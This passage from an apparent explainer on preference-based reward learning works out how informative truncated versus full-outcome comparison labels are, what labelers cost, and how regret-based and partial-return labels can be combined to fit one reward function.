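Hiding the result doesn't always make a label less informative. Under the logistic rule, the information one label gives about the size of a lead is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the tunnel. As the lead changes, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), and the variance of a single label is also p(1 − p). Statisticians measure information as the square of that rate divided by the variance, which leaves p(1 − p). With n independent labels, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

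| Comparison with the road | Lead | Probability of picking the tunnel | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tunnel worth the same as the road | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| Truncated tunnel clip | −2 | 12% | 0.105 | 38 |
| Successful tunnel trip, judged by result | +6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |
| Failed tunnel trip, judged by result | −14 | 0.00008% | 0.0000008 | about 4.8 million |

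A close comparison is informative because a small change in the lead noticeably changes people's choices. When nearly everyone picks the successful trip, leads of 6 and 8 produce similar choices. Estimating the tunnel's average value from visible results would take about 50,000 times as many labels as with truncated clips, mostly to measure the failures.

Assmus and colleagues ask for up to M labels on the same pair (M is 50 in their robot simulations) and estimate the size of the lead from the share of choices. For a successful tunnel trip, there is about an 88% chance that all 50 labels would favor the tunnel, and the logistic rule would then give an infinite lead. With the truncated clip, the chance of a unanimous result is about 0.2%.

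This advantage depends on how consistent the labelers are. Suppose they are noisy enough that every lead in the table is effectively a tenth as large. The truncated comparison then has a lead of −0.2, and the visible ones have leads of +0.6 and −1.4. Estimating the average from visible results takes only about a quarter more labels, and those labels can also be used to estimate the two rewards separately. Real labelers may be closer to this case. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, the better model assigned people's actual choices a typical probability of only about 57%.

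A designer can also make visible results more informative by choosing closer comparisons. If labelers compare the successful trip, worth 10, with another outcome worth 9, each label carries information of 0.197, more than a label on the truncated clip. They would need to compare a failed trip with something almost as bad.

Lopsided comparisons are still useful, because one label nearly always shows which option people prefer. Close comparisons take more labels, though often not many. With the truncated tunnel clip, a majority of five independent labels favors the road about 99% of the time.

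### What the labels cost in time

Training people to follow a rule takes about as long as the rest of the session. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour. They paid $7.50 for the training study and half that for the wording study, after noticing that people who hadn't learned a rule took about half as long. For 50 pairs, that is 15 cents a pair with training and 7.5 cents without it. But people need the training only once, so for someone who labels 1,000 pairs, the extra quarter of an hour adds less than half a cent per pair.

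The researchers also discarded the labels of 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first wording experiment. These people had either scored low on a quiz about the game or chosen a clip that ended in the worst possible way over one that didn't.

| Group | Excluded | "Can't tell" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training: neutral | 9 of 19 | 27 of 500 |
| Training: partial return | 9 of 19 | 3 of 500 |
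| Training: regret | 1 of 11 | 9 of 500 |
| Wording: neutral | 11 of 20 | 16 of 450 |
| Wording: immediate outcomes | 9 of 18 | 13 of 450 |
| Wording: decision-making | 13 of 22 | 8 of 450 |

The neutral groups also lost about half their members, so the remedies probably weren't the main cause of the losses. The game was hard to learn, and the researchers had found only nine suitable people for the decision-making question when they began to worry that the pool of available people had changed. The neutral groups also gave the most "can't tell" answers, so neither training nor a more specific question seems to make people less able to choose.

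Exclusions can affect the budget more than the length of the lesson does. In the wording study, if a project paid everyone, including the people it excluded, each usable person would cost $8.25 in the regret-trained group and $8.33 in the neutral group, even though the regret-trained people spent twice as long. The groups were small, so the regret-trained group's low exclusion rate could easily be luck.

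Hiding the endings would also remove one of the project's checks on labelers, because they could no longer fail by choosing a visible crash. Truncated clips could instead test attention with an obviously bad choice, such as a tunnel whose caption says it never works.

Ratings from the spaceship experiment support the researchers' suspicion that the regret lesson combined with a second game tired people. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people who had learned partial return. The regret group also rated their ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Neither difference was statistically significant when people labeled the same game they had trained on. A rating of 2.4 is still toward the easy end, so a shorter lesson might fix the problem.

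None of these figures covers truncated clips, which take less time to watch but require labelers to read a caption and weigh the odds. Some labelers may find that harder than reacting to an ending.

### Collecting both kinds of label

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of labels, each based on a different preference model, but they leave this to future work and have not tested it. With a lottery, for example, partial-return labels show that winning is better than losing, while regret labels show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner gets more information from both sets than from either one alone.

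In the tunnel example, the combination solves the problem of the rare labels. Labels on truncated clips put the tunnel 2 behind the road on average, and labels on successful trips put a good exit 6 ahead. The learner can then calculate the position of a bad exit without asking anyone about it:

(−2 − 0.6 × 6) / 0.4 = −14

With 38 labels of the first kind and 1,600 of the second, the standard error is about 1.5. Measuring the bad exit directly to within 0.5 would take millions of labels. Truncated clips with two different captions would need even fewer labels than the first approach. If the captions gave odds of 60% and 90%, about 260 labels would determine the bad exit to within 1.8 and the good exit to within 0.7. But that works only if labelers accept both sets of odds, which they don't need to do when they judge results.

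The learner has to keep the two sets apart and apply the right preference model to each, while fitting one reward function to both:

total loss = loss(decision labels, assuming regret) + loss(result labels, assuming partial return)

Fitting a single model to both sets of labels would bring back the mismatch that sent the van into the tunnel. The learner should also allow for people being more consistent at one task than the other, because the calculation above assumes that a lead of 1 means the same thing in both. Different people should probably provide each set, so that watching the endings can't affect how anyone judges the decisions.

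Having both sets of labels could also expose labelers' wrong beliefs. Suppose the result labels, including close comparisons for the failures, rate a good exit 6 above the road and a bad exit 14 below it. If the decision labels rate the tunnel 2 above the road, then the probability b that labelers assign to the tunnel working must satisfy 6b − 14(1 − b) = 2, which gives 80%. The designer can compare that figure with the trip records and correct the caption.
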